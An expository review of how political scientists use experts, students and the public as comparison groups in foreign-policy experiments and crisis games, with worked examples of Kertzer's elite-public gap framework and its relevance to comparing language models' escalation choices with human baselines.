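# Experts, students and the public as human comparison groups in foreign-policy experiments and crisis games

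## Experts, students and the public, and the ways their decisions can differ

Researchers use foreign-policy experiments and crisis games to study how people decide about war. They present a fictional crisis to a group of people and record whether the group chooses to negotiate, threaten or strike. Some researchers recruit military officers, diplomats or members of parliament, but many more recruit university students or citizens who are paid to answer surveys. Political scientists disagree about how far one group's choices can represent another's.

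That disagreement now matters outside political science, because researchers have begun to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same kind of crisis. A study may report that a model escalates more than "humans" do, but the humans differ from study to study. Escalation here means moving to a more violent or more threatening action, as scored by the study. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) used 214 national security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) used groups of students at American universities, who played countries and international organisations in a simulation that was part of their degree programme. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models with the recorded behaviour of real parties to territorial superpower disputes between 1945 and 2015. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*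 (2025) compares seven models with one another and leaves a comparison with scholars or foreign-policy professionals to future research.

The description of the human group also becomes less specific when one paper summarises another. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) mentions the national security experts in its summary of Lamparth and colleagues, but then describes the models as more aggressive than "human participants". Someone who reads only the second half of that sentence could just as easily assume the participants were undergraduates.

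### The groups and how researchers recruit them

Professionals are people who work or have worked in the military, intelligence, diplomacy or security policy. Elites, the wider group that political scientists usually study, include professionals, elected politicians and senior officials. A public sample consists of adults who are not elites, drawn from a national survey panel or an online labour market such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for money. A student sample consists of university students, who often play the part of officials.

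"Elite" is the least consistently defined of these terms. Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, reserve it for core decision-makers who hold top positions, have the highest authority in their branch and exercise significant influence over political change. Their examples range from legislators and ambassadors to presidents. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation that has surveyed American "opinion leaders" since the 1970s, includes a much wider range of people. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, report that the mailing list for the Council's 2018 survey had 6,335 people, including 595 executive branch officials and 1,575 congressional aides. The rest were academics, journalists, think-tank experts and leaders of businesses, unions, charities and religious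 bodies. The researchers defend this breadth by arguing that governments largely draw their officials from this pool, and that many respondents now outside government once served in it, some at high levels. This is a fair defence for a study of the foreign-policy establishment, but it would be weaker for a claim about how military officers decide.

The same survey shows how much harder elites are to reach than the public. The polling firm YouGov paid and interviewed 1,153 members of the public in nine days, then matched them down to a sample of 1,000 on gender, age, race, education and politics. To recruit elites, the researchers gathered addresses from a subscription directory and several other lists, emailed invitations in the name of the Council's president, and sent four reminders. The first email reached most of the 6,335 addresses, but only 1,540 recipients opened it and 278 clicked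 through. When the survey closed after more than eleven weeks, the elite sample had 588 people, about 9% of those on the list. Across seven such paired surveys between 2004 and 2024, Kertzer and colleagues count 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public.

Students cost the least effort, since they are already on campus and a simulation can form part of a course.

Professionals and other elites are hard to recruit because they are few and busy. Vis and Stolwijk (2021) point out in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites* that gatekeepers often control access to them. Payment helps less than it does with the public because anti-corruption rules forbid many officials to accept it. Dietrich and colleagues add that officials are wary of revealing how they reach decisions, and that researchers often have to promise anonymity to persuade them to take part.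 Hardt needed six months to meet 120 civilian and military officials at NATO individually for a five-minute experiment. Swedlund, who surveyed aid officials in Africa, had too few respondents from each agency to compare the agencies, and had in any case promised not to identify them. A well-known experiment on how officers choose between options in a crisis used 44 members of the US Air Force.

A low response rate does little harm to an elite sample if the people who answer resemble those who don't. In the studies that Vis and Stolwijk reviewed, response rates ranged from 10% in some surveys of American legislators to 90% in a few studies of members of parliament. In one experiment with American state legislators, the response rate was about 30% by post and 10% online, and both sets of respondents were representative of the legislators as a whole. Researchers could check this because a legislature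 has a membership list. The "foreign policy establishment" has no such list, and Kertzer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say how representative their elite sample is.

### Vignette experiments and crisis games

In a vignette experiment, each participant reads a short scenario and answers questions about it, usually alone and within minutes. The researcher writes two or more versions that differ in one detail, such as whether an enemy has fired on a ship, and assigns them at random. Any difference between the average answers that is larger than chance would produce therefore comes from that detail. The researcher may also give participants a role. In an experiment by Bayram and Graham that Dietrich and colleagues discuss, students acted as a "top-level foreign policy advisor to the President" and recommended how to fund international organisations, after reading that the United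 States and the other member states either agreed or disagreed about policy and budget.

A crisis game is a wargame in which players take the role of decision-makers and choose responses to a crisis as it unfolds. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, said in an interview with the Hoover Institution that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Players often sit in teams and argue before they choose, and their earlier moves may affect their later ones. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, recommend the method for rare events and for subjects on which evidence is hard to observe, which would include the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis. Team play gives researchers fewer decisions to analyse. If five players reach one decision together, a hundred players supply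 only twenty decisions. A game can include random assignment, with some teams receiving one version of the crisis and some another, but many games run a single scenario, which makes it hard to tell why the players chose as they did.

### Kertzer's framework: levels and treatment effects

When someone objects that students are not generals, the objection can mean several things. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, separates them with one equation:

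Y = a + B1X + B2Z + B3XZ

Y is the choice or attitude under study, X is the situation, and Z is the actor's characteristics. The constant a is the value of Y when X and Z are both zero. B1 measures how much a change in the situation affects Y for an actor whose Z is zero. B2 measures how much the actor's characteristics affect Y when X is zero, and B3 measures how much those characteristics alter the actor's reaction to a change in the situation.

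Elites and the public can therefore differ in their attitudes, with one group favouring force more than the other in the same situation. They can differ in their traits (Z), such as age or the number of crises they have served in. They can also differ in their response to the situation, so that the same event changes one group's support for force more than the other's. A difference in traits is the easiest to show but the weakest evidence that the groups' decisions differ. Officers have more military experience than students, but experience changes the level of support for force only if its B2 is not zero, and changes the response to events only if its B3 is not zero. A critic who has shown that two groups have different traits still has to show that the difference affects the result in question.

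In an invented example, researchers describe a dispute between two countries to students and officers and ask whether they would support a military strike. A randomly chosen half of each group also reads that the other side has committed a provocation. The provocation raises support from 40% to 55% among students and from 60% to 75% among officers. With X = 1 for the provocation and Z = 1 for officers, the equation has the following values.

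| | No provocation | Provocation | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | a = 40% | a + B1 = 55% | B1 = 15 points |
| Officers | a + B2 = 60% | a + B1 + B2 + B3 = 75% | B1 + B3 = 15 points |
| Officers minus students | B2 = 20 points | B2 + B3 = 20 points | B3 = 0 |

A level is how often, or how strongly, a group chooses an option under given conditions. Each of the four percentages is a level, and the officers' levels are 20 points above the students'. A treatment effect is how much the randomly assigned change in the scenario changes a group's choices, and here it is 15 points in both groups. An estimate based on these students would therefore be 20 points too low for the share of officers who would back a strike, but correct for the effect of a provocation on officers' support.

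The bottom right cell, one group's treatment effect minus the other's, is the difference-in-differences, or B3 in the equation. Had the provocation moved the officers only from 60% to 65%, B3 would be minus 10 points, and the effect among students would have been three times the effect among officers. To estimate B3, researchers need a paired experiment, in which they assign treatments at random and run the same experiment on an elite sample and a non-elite sample. Kertzer's meta-analysis included only such pairs, according to Guntermann and Lenz's re-examination of his work.

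B3 is hard to measure precisely because elites are scarce. Suppose a paired experiment had samples as large as the Chicago Council's in 2018 (588 elites and 1,000 members of the public) and produced the percentages in the table. The estimate of B3 would have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. A result of "no difference" would then be compatible with a true difference of 5 or even 8 points, which is large relative to the 15-point effect. With only 44 officers, the standard error of the officers' own treatment effect would be about 14 points, nearly as large as the effect, even before any comparison with students.

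Whether the two groups respond alike also depends on the scale. In percentage points, their responses are identical. In odds, which many statistical models use, the provocation multiplies the students' odds of supporting a strike by 1.83 and the officers' by 2. The discrepancy is small here, but it grows as a group's starting level nears 0 or 100%, where there is little room left to move. Researchers who claim that two groups react alike should therefore state which scale they used.

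### Composition and expertise

A 20-point gap between officers and students invites the explanation that officers know something about war that students don't. The gap could also exist because officers are older and more of them are men. Kertzer therefore splits Z into the traits that make someone an elite, such as expertise and experience in office, and all the other traits in which elites happen to differ from the public. With E for the first set and C for the second, the equation becomes:

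Y = a + B1X + (b1E + b2C) + X(c1E + c2C)

The two b terms replace B2 and account for gaps in levels, while the two c terms replace B3 and account for gaps in response. A composition effect is the part of a gap due to C (age, sex, education or similar traits) rather than to expertise.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that men in both groups support a strike 25 percentage points more often than women do, and that 90% of the officers but only half of the students are men. The 40-point difference in the share of men then produces 0.4 × 25 = 10 points of the gap between officers and students, which is half of what looked like the effect of professional judgement. A researcher could have removed that half by recruiting more male students or by giving male students' answers more weight.

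The other 10 points cannot safely be credited to expertise, because they also include the effects of any traits that the researcher did not measure. A particular problem is that people who favour force may be more likely to join the army in the first place. Dietrich and colleagues report that Sheffer and colleagues raise the same possibility about legislators, suggesting that elections may select people who already decide in certain ways. Because researchers can randomly assign a provocation but not a career, they can establish the provocation's causal effect within each group but can only describe the gap between groups. Comparing elites with one another offers a partial check, since those with more experience should differ from the rest if experience is the cause. Kertzer and colleagues, who studied how well elites judge public opinion, found no difference between respondents with and without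 government experience.

Researchers need to separate the effects of training from those of age and sex if they want to claim that training makes people more or less restrained. They can ignore the distinction if they only want to predict what a group of officers will choose, because any effects of age and sex will also be present among real officers.

### What a claim about a model asserts

A language model added to the invented experiment might support the strike in 50% of runs without the provocation and 65% with it. The claim that the model escalates more than humans is about levels of support. It is true compared with the students, whose support is 10 points lower than the model's, but false compared with the officers, whose support is 10 points higher. The claim that the model reacts to threats as people do is about treatment effects, and it is true compared with either group.

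Neither claim implies the other. A model that chose the strike in 90% of runs, with or without provocation, would escalate more than both groups but would not react to the threat at all. To compare levels, a researcher can give the model and the humans the same scenario and count their choices, but the result depends on who the humans were. To compare treatment effects, the researcher must vary the scenario at random for both, and the choice of human group matters only to the extent that B3 differs from zero. Lamparth and colleagues report in one abstract that the models' simulated responses can be more aggressive, which concerns levels, and that changes in the scenario affect those responses significantly, which concerns treatment effects.

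"As people do" can be read loosely, to mean that a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's, or strictly, to mean that they also shift by a similar amount. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave several models the materials of a well-known survey experiment on how accurate people judge statements to be, a subject far from war. The models reproduced the direction of several effects found in people, but the sizes varied between models and did not consistently match the human results. In the strike example, a model whose support rose by 3 points after the provocation and one whose support rose by 40 would both move in the same direction as the students and the officers, so only the strict reading could distinguish either model from a person.

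## Arguments for and against students as stand-ins for officials

Students could replace officials in an experiment if the differences between the two groups did not affect how they decide about war. Many political scientists doubt that this condition holds, because officials have expertise that students lack and have been selected and trained over long careers. Defenders of student samples reply that these differences often do not matter in studies of how people react to a change in the scenario.

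### The case that officials decide differently

Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013), in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, object that research on decision-making relies almost entirely on students, while elites make the most important decisions, such as whether to threaten war. They conclude from work in psychology and behavioural economics that highly experienced elites are more likely than people with less relevant experience to decide as rational-choice theories assume, and probably bargain more skilfully. But they also conclude that elites are more prone to overconfidence, which makes their decisions worse.

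The expertise Hafner-Burton and colleagues have in mind is domain-specific. It comes from practice with one kind of problem and may not carry over to others. In the classic demonstration, *Perception in Chess* (1973), which they cite, Chase and Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. His general memory was no better than theirs, but he recognised familiar groups of pieces. Similarly, an experienced officer might recognise troop movements near a border as a routine exercise, where a student would see a threat. The officer might also mistake a real attack for another exercise. If expertise works this way, professionals should react more strongly than students to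 details that are meaningful in their field, but they wouldn't necessarily escalate less.

Economists use guessing games to measure strategic reasoning, the ability to work out how an opponent will respond. In a common version, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and so on. In a crisis, a player who thinks further ahead should avoid a strike if the enemy is sure to retaliate, but should also be better at spotting when a threat would make the enemy back down.

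Patience is similarly ambiguous. Someone who gives more weight to the future will take the later costs of a war more seriously, but can also hold out longer in a standoff. Of these traits, only overconfidence points clearly towards escalation, since leaders who overrate their chances of winning will demand more and accept more risk.

Having a skill also doesn't determine how a person will use it. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), whom Hafner-Burton and colleagues also cite, had world-class chess players play the centipede game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. A player who reasons backwards from the last move should take the money at once. The chess players almost never did, although many of them reasoned backwards correctly in another game that tested only that skill.

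Hafner-Burton and colleagues' article includes a case study of American bargaining with North Korea. They argue that changes in the experience of the officials in charge explain the large changes in American signals between 2002 and 2006 better than rival accounts such as "Iraq fatigue". They claim only that this explanation is plausible, which seems right for a single case in which much else changed, including North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. The case study also compares more experienced officials with less experienced ones. If experience made the difference there, "elites" vary too much for any handful of them to represent the rest.

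Kertzer associates the argument from selection with the international relations scholar Dale Copeland. People reach high office through a long series of appointments, promotions and elections, and many drop out on the way. Those who remain may already have differed from their classmates at twenty, before they had any professional experience. The predicted effect on escalation depends on which traits the competition rewards. A military that promotes careful planners will end up with cautious generals, while voters who like toughness may elect leaders who are quicker to threaten.

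Kertzer associates the argument from training with William Riker, a founder of rational choice theory in political science. Officials have faced similar problems many times and have had the chance to correct their mistakes, while a student in a laboratory faces an unfamiliar problem once. Officials should therefore be less sensitive to details that ought not to matter, such as whether a briefing describes the same expected outcome in lives saved or lives lost. The argument predicts a smaller treatment effect among officials, even if training leaves their overall support for force unchanged.

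Comparing people at different career stages could also help separate the effects of selection and training. If training makes officers different, new cadets should resemble other students and then change as they gain experience. If the difference comes from who joins, it should already be present among new cadets. Selection through promotion could also make veterans differ from cadets, even if no individual had changed. To distinguish that from training, a researcher would have to follow the same people over time.

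### Does experience improve political judgment?

The argument from expertise assumes that people learn from experience in politics as they do in chess. The best-known evidence against this is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. As a group, the experts did worse than they would have by giving all three answers the same probability. Within a given field, specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields.

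Tetlock also tested undergraduates, who received only a short briefing and did worse than both groups of experts. Some knowledge of politics therefore helped, but more knowledge soon stopped helping. This is consistent with a gap between students and professionals, but not with one that keeps growing with every year in office.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that experience produces reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and people get enough practice, with prompt feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, but crises between nuclear powers are rare and differ from one another, and a leader who backs down never learns what would have happened after a strike. Hardly anyone gets practice at deciding whether to start a war, although officers may get plenty at planning operations.

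None of this shows that professionals choose as students do. Tetlock measured the accuracy of forecasts, and a general who predicts no better than a student may still choose differently because of military doctrine, a sense of duty or greater confidence. Haigh and List (2005), also cited by Hafner-Burton and colleagues, found such a difference in finance. They gave professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and undergraduates the same series of gambles, and varied how often people saw their results. Frequent feedback usually makes people more reluctant to take a good bet, because they notice each loss, and this effect was larger for the traders than for the students. This is the opposite of what one would expect if professionals were more rational than students.

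Even this experiment can't show that trading made the traders more sensitive to losses, since people who watch their losses closely may be more likely to become traders. Comparisons of officials with students have the same weakness, because researchers can't assign careers at random. Conscription lotteries come close to random assignment for military service, but there is no equivalent for posts such as national security adviser.

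### When a student sample gives the right treatment effect

Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, accept that students differ from other people but deny that this is a problem in itself. They put the burden of proof on critics, who should name the trait that would make students respond differently and explain why it would. Their statistical model has the same form as Kertzer's equation, but with T in place of X, where T is 1 for participants who receive the treatment and 0 for the rest. The interaction term, B3TZ, allows the effect of the treatment to depend on a trait Z. The treatment effect is B1 + B3Z for someone with a given Z, so the average effect in a sample is B1 plus B3 times the sample's average Z. If B3 is zero, the average Z drops out, and a sample of students will on average show the same treatment effect as any other sample.

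Druckman and Kam simulated an experiment in which half of 200 participants received a persuasive message. They gave each participant a value, Z, from 0 to 1 for how settled the person's opinion already was. Z was 0 for 90% of the simulated students and 1 for the rest, and they reversed these shares for a sample of political activists. The values for the general public clustered around 0.5. They ran each simulation 1,000 times. When the message had an effect of 4 on everyone, the estimates centred on 4 in all three samples. They then made the effect depend on Z, so that it fell from 5 when Z was 0 to zero when Z was 1. The estimates now centred on 4.5 for students, 2.5 for the public and 0.5 for activists. But when they added an interaction term to the analysis, which let the estimated effect vary with Z, every sample gave the correct values on average (an effect of 5 when Z was 0, and a change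 of −5 as Z rose to 1), even though only one student in ten had a settled opinion.

The same arithmetic works for a decision about war. Suppose a provocation raises support for a strike by 10 percentage points among people who trust the other country and by 20 points among people who distrust it, and that 30% of students and 70% of officials distrust it. The average effect is 13 points among students and 17 among officials, so the students' average is too low. But because the students include both kinds of people, a researcher can estimate the two effects separately and weight them by the officials' shares, which gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 points. Students are enough here if distrustful students react to the provocation as distrustful officials do.

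Now suppose the effect depends on whether a person has ever helped to manage a real crisis. It is 15 points for people who haven't and 5 points for people who have. If 80% of officials and none of the students have this experience, the average effect is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 points among officials and 15 points among students. Weighting the student sample can't correct the overestimate, because the sample includes nobody with crisis experience. Recruiting more students would reduce the margin of error but leave the bias unchanged.

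Some traits fall between these cases because they vary only a little among students. Druckman and Kam point out that estimates are still correct on average when a trait varies slightly, but concede that the estimates may be imprecise. The imprecision can be severe in a sample like theirs, where only 20 of the 200 simulated students had settled opinions. If the outcome were a yes-or-no choice about a strike, with opinion evenly divided and ten of those 20 students in each condition, the 95% margin of error for the effect among them would be about 44 percentage points either way.

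### How far the defence extends to officials

Druckman and Kam used a 2006 survey to test how often American college students differ from the general public on traits that matter. They found no significant difference between students and other adults in party identification, ideology, social trust or how closely they followed politics, among other traits. Students did differ in religious attendance, political knowledge and some of their news habits. These results are reassuring for researchers who want to generalise from students to citizens. They offer little help with officials, whose distinctive traits include experience of crises, access to secret intelligence and responsibility for the outcome, all of which hardly vary among students.

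The critics have therefore met part of their burden of proof by naming traits that a student sample can't supply, but they still have to show that B3 is not zero for those traits. Druckman and Kam raise this objection to Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, who compared officers with students and concluded that student samples are often inappropriate. Druckman and Kam consider that conclusion premature because the study found average differences without establishing which traits caused them. They add that even a student sample with limited variation in expertise, age, accountability and gender could have revealed how those traits alter the treatment effect. That is reasonable for gender but doubtful for accountability, because a student in an experiment doesn't answer to anyone for a failed operation.

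Druckman and Kam also think that critics pay too much attention to who takes part in a study and too little to its setting and timing. One of their examples is an experiment by Druckman about a proposed publicly owned casino, which was being debated politically at the time. Some respondents read about its economic benefits, some about its social costs, and a control group read neither. Among attentive respondents, those who read about the economic benefits held much the same opinions as the control group, probably because the public debate had already exposed everyone to the economic argument. Similarly, a vignette about a provocation by a familiar adversary may barely move officials because they took such behaviour into account long before the experiment. A smaller effect among officials would then be a poor guide to how they would react to a provocation that surprised them.

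Some researchers care less about whether an experiment resembles everyday life than about whether participants take it seriously. Students have some advantages here, since they are used to following complicated instructions and small payments motivate them. A student who works hard at a crisis scenario may well give more useful answers than an official who rushes through it, at least about how people weigh the information they are given.

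### Why the defence does not cover levels

Druckman and Kam defend student samples only for estimating causal effects. They acknowledge that their simulated students would be the wrong sample for estimating how settled the general public's opinions are, but they regard such description as outside the purpose of an experiment. Many claims about escalation, such as the share of people who would order a strike, are descriptive in this way.

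With random assignment, the average outcomes in the untreated and treated groups both include a + (B2 × the average Z), and the treated group's average also includes the treatment effect. Subtracting the untreated average from the treated one removes the B2 term, but a level is a single average, so it still includes that term.

The simulations didn't reveal this problem because Druckman and Kam set B2 to zero, which gave the untreated groups in all three samples the same expected average. If B2 had been 3, those averages would have been 0.3 for students, 1.5 for the public and 2.7 for activists, but the treatment effects would not have changed. Researchers could therefore use students to estimate the message's effect correctly and still put the activists' untreated average at a ninth of its true value.

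Differences in age, sex, party and attitudes to the military could all distort an estimate of a level, such as how often officials would choose force, even if none of them changes how people respond to a treatment. Researchers can adjust for a trait that they have measured and that varies enough among students, but a class of twenty-year-olds has no fifty-year-olds to weight more heavily. Druckman and Kam place the burden of proof on critics of student samples. For levels, the burden therefore shifts to researchers who use students, and they have to show that students and officials start from the same level.

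## Paired experiments on how elites and publics respond

Critics and defenders of student samples disagree about whether B3 is zero, that is, whether the same event changes two groups' choices by the same amount. Kertzer's article, which includes the equation, also presents a meta-analysis of this question, covering 26 studies from 12 countries, with 48 paired experiments and 162 treatments. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The other participants came from the general public or from convenience samples of people who are easy to recruit, such as students.

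Only some of the studies concern foreign policy. Others examine whether newspaper opinion pieces change readers' views, how people behave in a lobbying game, or what people expect to happen to candidates who support political violence.

### How Kertzer counted the gaps

For each treatment, Kertzer calculated the difference-in-differences, D, as an estimate of B3. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors, so it depends mostly on the smaller sample. Suppose 100 elites and 1,000 members of the public answer a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided. The treatment effect has a standard error of 10 percentage points among elites and 3.2 among the public, which gives 10.5 for D. D then has to reach about 21 points to be significant at the 5% level. If a treatment raised support by 10 points among the public and 25 among elites, the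 15-point difference would usually not be significant. Recruiting 10,000 members of the public would reduce the standard error of D only to about 10.

Kertzer found significant gaps between elites and the public for 39 of the 162 treatments (24%). Some of these were probably false positives, since testing at the 5% level would produce about eight significant gaps even if elites and the public always reacted alike.

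Kertzer therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Each gap has a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the groups really react alike. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/162, the next with 0.05 × 2/162, and so on. The last gap whose p-value falls below its own threshold counts as significant, as does every gap ranked before it. Nineteen of the 162 gaps (11.7%) remained significant. With the usual limit of 5%, the nineteenth p-value must have been below 0.0059, and about one of the 19 may still be a false alarm.

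In three of the significant gaps, the treatment pushed elites and the public in opposite directions. In the others, one group reacted more strongly than the other.

Kertzer finds that treatment effects in the elite and public samples do not differ significantly 88% of the time, but this figure overstates how often the two groups react alike. Before correction for multiple testing, 39 gaps were significant. If about eight of these arose by chance, the other 31 were real, and they make up 19% of all treatments. Small elite samples will have hidden more. The correction makes the 19 surviving gaps more trustworthy but also discards some real ones.

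### Larger gaps with students and in security

Kertzer also ran a meta-regression, in which each observation is an estimated gap rather than a person, to find which kinds of experiment have larger gaps. On outcomes that run from 0 to 1, gaps were 0.125 larger when the non-elites were students and 0.106 larger when the experiment concerned international security. Gaps were especially large when researchers compared military officers with undergraduates.

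If the two coefficients add up, the gap between elites and students in a security experiment should be about 23 points larger than the gap between elites and the general public in a non-security experiment. That difference would be larger than the 15-point effect of the provocation in the invented example of students and officers.

The headline figure of 88% is therefore least informative about the comparison that matters most for crisis games, between students and the officers or security officials they might replace in decisions about force. The figure combines that comparison with many others in which the groups, the subject or both are quite different, such as politicians and citizens who read the same opinion piece. It also covers only treatment effects, whereas a crisis game with a single scenario measures levels.

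The meta-regression should also be read with caution. Even when the true gap is zero, one group will come out ahead by chance, usually by more in small samples. With 44 officers and 44 students answering a yes-or-no question, the standard error of the gap is about 20 points, so the average gap, ignoring its direction, would be about 16 points even if officers and students reacted identically. Giving imprecise estimates less weight can reduce this problem but can't remove it. A few studies may also have had a lot of influence. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz's experiment on officers and students contributed several treatments, and it counts both as a security experiment and as one with a student sample.

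### Treatments that moved nobody

A researcher may find no gap between elites and the public because both groups reacted in the same way, or because neither reacted at all. This ambiguity was the main concern of Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. Survey respondents often pay little attention, and a treatment they barely notice can't show whether elites react differently.

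Guntermann and Lenz first removed 23 treatments that they thought did not belong in the analysis. Twelve came from the study of opinion pieces and tested whether a piece on one issue changed opinions on unrelated issues, where the researchers had expected no effect. In six others, the outcome looked like a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed or absorbed the treatment. Three concerned what people thought of experiments or questionnaires, and the last two were placebo comparisons from the lobbying game. Guntermann and Lenz then pooled similar treatments within the same study, which reduced the remaining 139 effects to 90 and made the estimates more precise.

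The exclusions alone left the share of significant gaps at 12%, but pooling raised it to 23%. Guntermann and Lenz conclude that Kertzer's claim still holds, and the average size of the gaps changed little. But the share rose once the estimates became more precise, which suggests that imprecision had kept some gaps from reaching significance. The table gives the counts of significant gaps after correction for the false discovery rate.

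| Treatments included | Significant gaps |
|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's treatments | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| After the 23 exclusions | 16 of 139 (12%) |
| After exclusions and pooling | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| More than 50 elites in the sample | 18 of 69 (26%) |
| Elites took part in person | 10 of 52 (19%) |
| Well-known psychological biases left out | 20 of 66 (30%) |
| Study included a manipulation check | 6 of 13 (46%) |
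| Treatment had a significant effect on the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Treatment had a significant effect on elites | 19 of 30 (63%) |

Only 7% of the gaps between elite and public responses were significant where neither group reacted significantly, compared with 63% where both did. Guntermann and Lenz suspect that most of the treatments may have failed to influence anyone, in which case the meta-analysis provides less evidence about elites than it seems to. They also cite an estimate that the average quantitative study in political science has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tests for. Many of the treatments that appeared to have no effect may therefore have had one that the samples were too small to detect.

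It isn't clear how rare the successful treatments were, because Guntermann and Lenz give different totals for the set that the 28 and the 30 come from. The total is 139 in their discussion of the results and 162 in their conclusion, while the notes to their charts imply the 90 pooled effects. The public therefore reacted significantly to 20%, 17% or 31% of the treatments, depending on which total is used.

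### How selection inflates the gaps

The 63% figure may overstate how often elites react differently from the public when a treatment works. Guntermann and Lenz identified these treatments by their significant effects on elites, and an effect is more likely to be significant when chance has made it look larger than it is.

Suppose a treatment raises support for a strike by exactly 10 points among both elites and the public, and researchers test it on 200 elites and 2,000 members of the public. If opinion is evenly divided, the estimate for elites has a standard error of about 7 points and must reach 14 to be significant. It does so in 29% of such experiments, and in those it averages 18 points, while the estimate for the public still averages 10. Someone who looked only at those experiments would therefore see an average gap of 8 points when the true gap is zero. The gap would be significant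 in about 9% of them, compared with 5% of all the experiments.

Selection alone could not have produced the 63%, though, because it changes which gaps end up in the group of 30 but doesn't create new ones. If elites and the public always reacted alike, chance would produce significant gaps for about 5% of all the treatments. That is between four and five if the total is 90, seven if it is 139 and eight if it is 162. Even if all of them were among the 30 treatments that moved elites, they would make up only 15%, 23% or 27% of that group. Guntermann and Lenz counted 19 of 30. Treatments from the same study share participants, so the number of false positives could vary more than it would if the treatments were independent, but 19 is more than twice the largest of these expected numbers.

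Some of the gaps must therefore be real, but 63% is probably still too high for treatments that work. Selecting treatments with large effects on elites also selects for those that elites react to more strongly than the public does. A treatment that moved both groups by 6 points would rarely be included, because elite samples are too small to detect an effect of that size. The 7% figure has the opposite bias, because leaving out every significant effect also leaves out most of the large gaps.

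A manipulation check offers a fairer way to choose treatments because it tests whether participants noticed the treatment, regardless of what they decided. Of the 13 treatments from studies with such a check, 6 had significant gaps. Guntermann and Lenz rightly say that 13 is too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 75%, so these cases can't show whether most treatments produce gaps.

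### Sunk costs among officials and politicians

In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, Renshon (2015) found a gap in escalation of commitment that an overall average would have hidden. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more resources into a failing course of action to make up for earlier losses. It differs from military escalation, although a leader who keeps sending troops to a losing war does both.

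Renshon compared 77 elites with 64 adults from the Boston area, matched as closely as he could on demographic traits. The elites were participants in a Harvard programme for senior government employees and military officers, and many were colonels or civilians of similar seniority. He avoided students because no undergraduate has the authority of a senior official. He also cites his work with Kertzer, in which students who were asked to act like leaders acted more like themselves.

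Renshon randomly assigned participants to write about a situation at work in which they might lose status, one in which they might gain it, or a typical working day. They then played the "Island Game", in which each person controlled half of an island and had 100 units of soldiers worth 10 cents each. On each turn, a player could leave with the remaining money or commit up to 15 units to take more territory. Capturing the whole island would earn $200, but Renshon set the odds so that players kept losing ground, and nobody won the prize. He measured escalation of commitment by the number of units a player committed.

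Writing about a loss of status made people feel lower in status, as intended, but across the whole sample it did not significantly increase the number of units they spent. Leaders and other adults spent similar amounts after writing about a typical day, but leaders spent less than the other adults after writing about a loss of status. In Kertzer's terms, B2 was close to zero but B3 was not. This is the reverse of the invented example, in which students and officers had different levels but the same treatment effect.

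The sample of 141 was small for this kind of result, with about 23 people in each of the six combinations of group and essay, and the gap between leaders and other adults was only moderately significant. The evidence was stronger when Renshon replaced the two groups with measures of power, such as how many people a participant had supervised. Some of the Boston adults had more authority than some of the leaders. This supports Druckman and Kam's argument that researchers can use a non-elite sample if the trait that matters varies enough within it. The same pattern might have appeared in a sample of managers but could not have appeared in a class of students.

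Sheffer and colleagues (2018), whose study is also in Kertzer's meta-analysis, found nearly the opposite with elected politicians. They used decision tasks to compare serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with non-politicians. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors of choice, and were more likely to escalate commitment after sunk costs.

Both sets of results could be correct. Renshon's leaders had mostly risen through promotion in the civil service or the armed forces, whereas Sheffer and colleagues' politicians had been elected. His leaders also did better than other people only after thinking about a loss of status, and they played for real money. But anyone who pooled the two samples as "elites" could easily conclude that elites handle sunk costs much as everyone else does, which neither study found.

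### Risks in words and in numbers

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested professionals on something closer to their daily work. Intelligence analysts often describe a risk in words such as "likely", partly because they fear that a number would look more scientific than it is and encourage leaders to act. The researchers recruited 407 mid-career professionals studying at two American military colleges. Most were American officers at or just below the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from intelligence, diplomacy and related agencies. More than 95% of those invited took part. The public sample was 3,017 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

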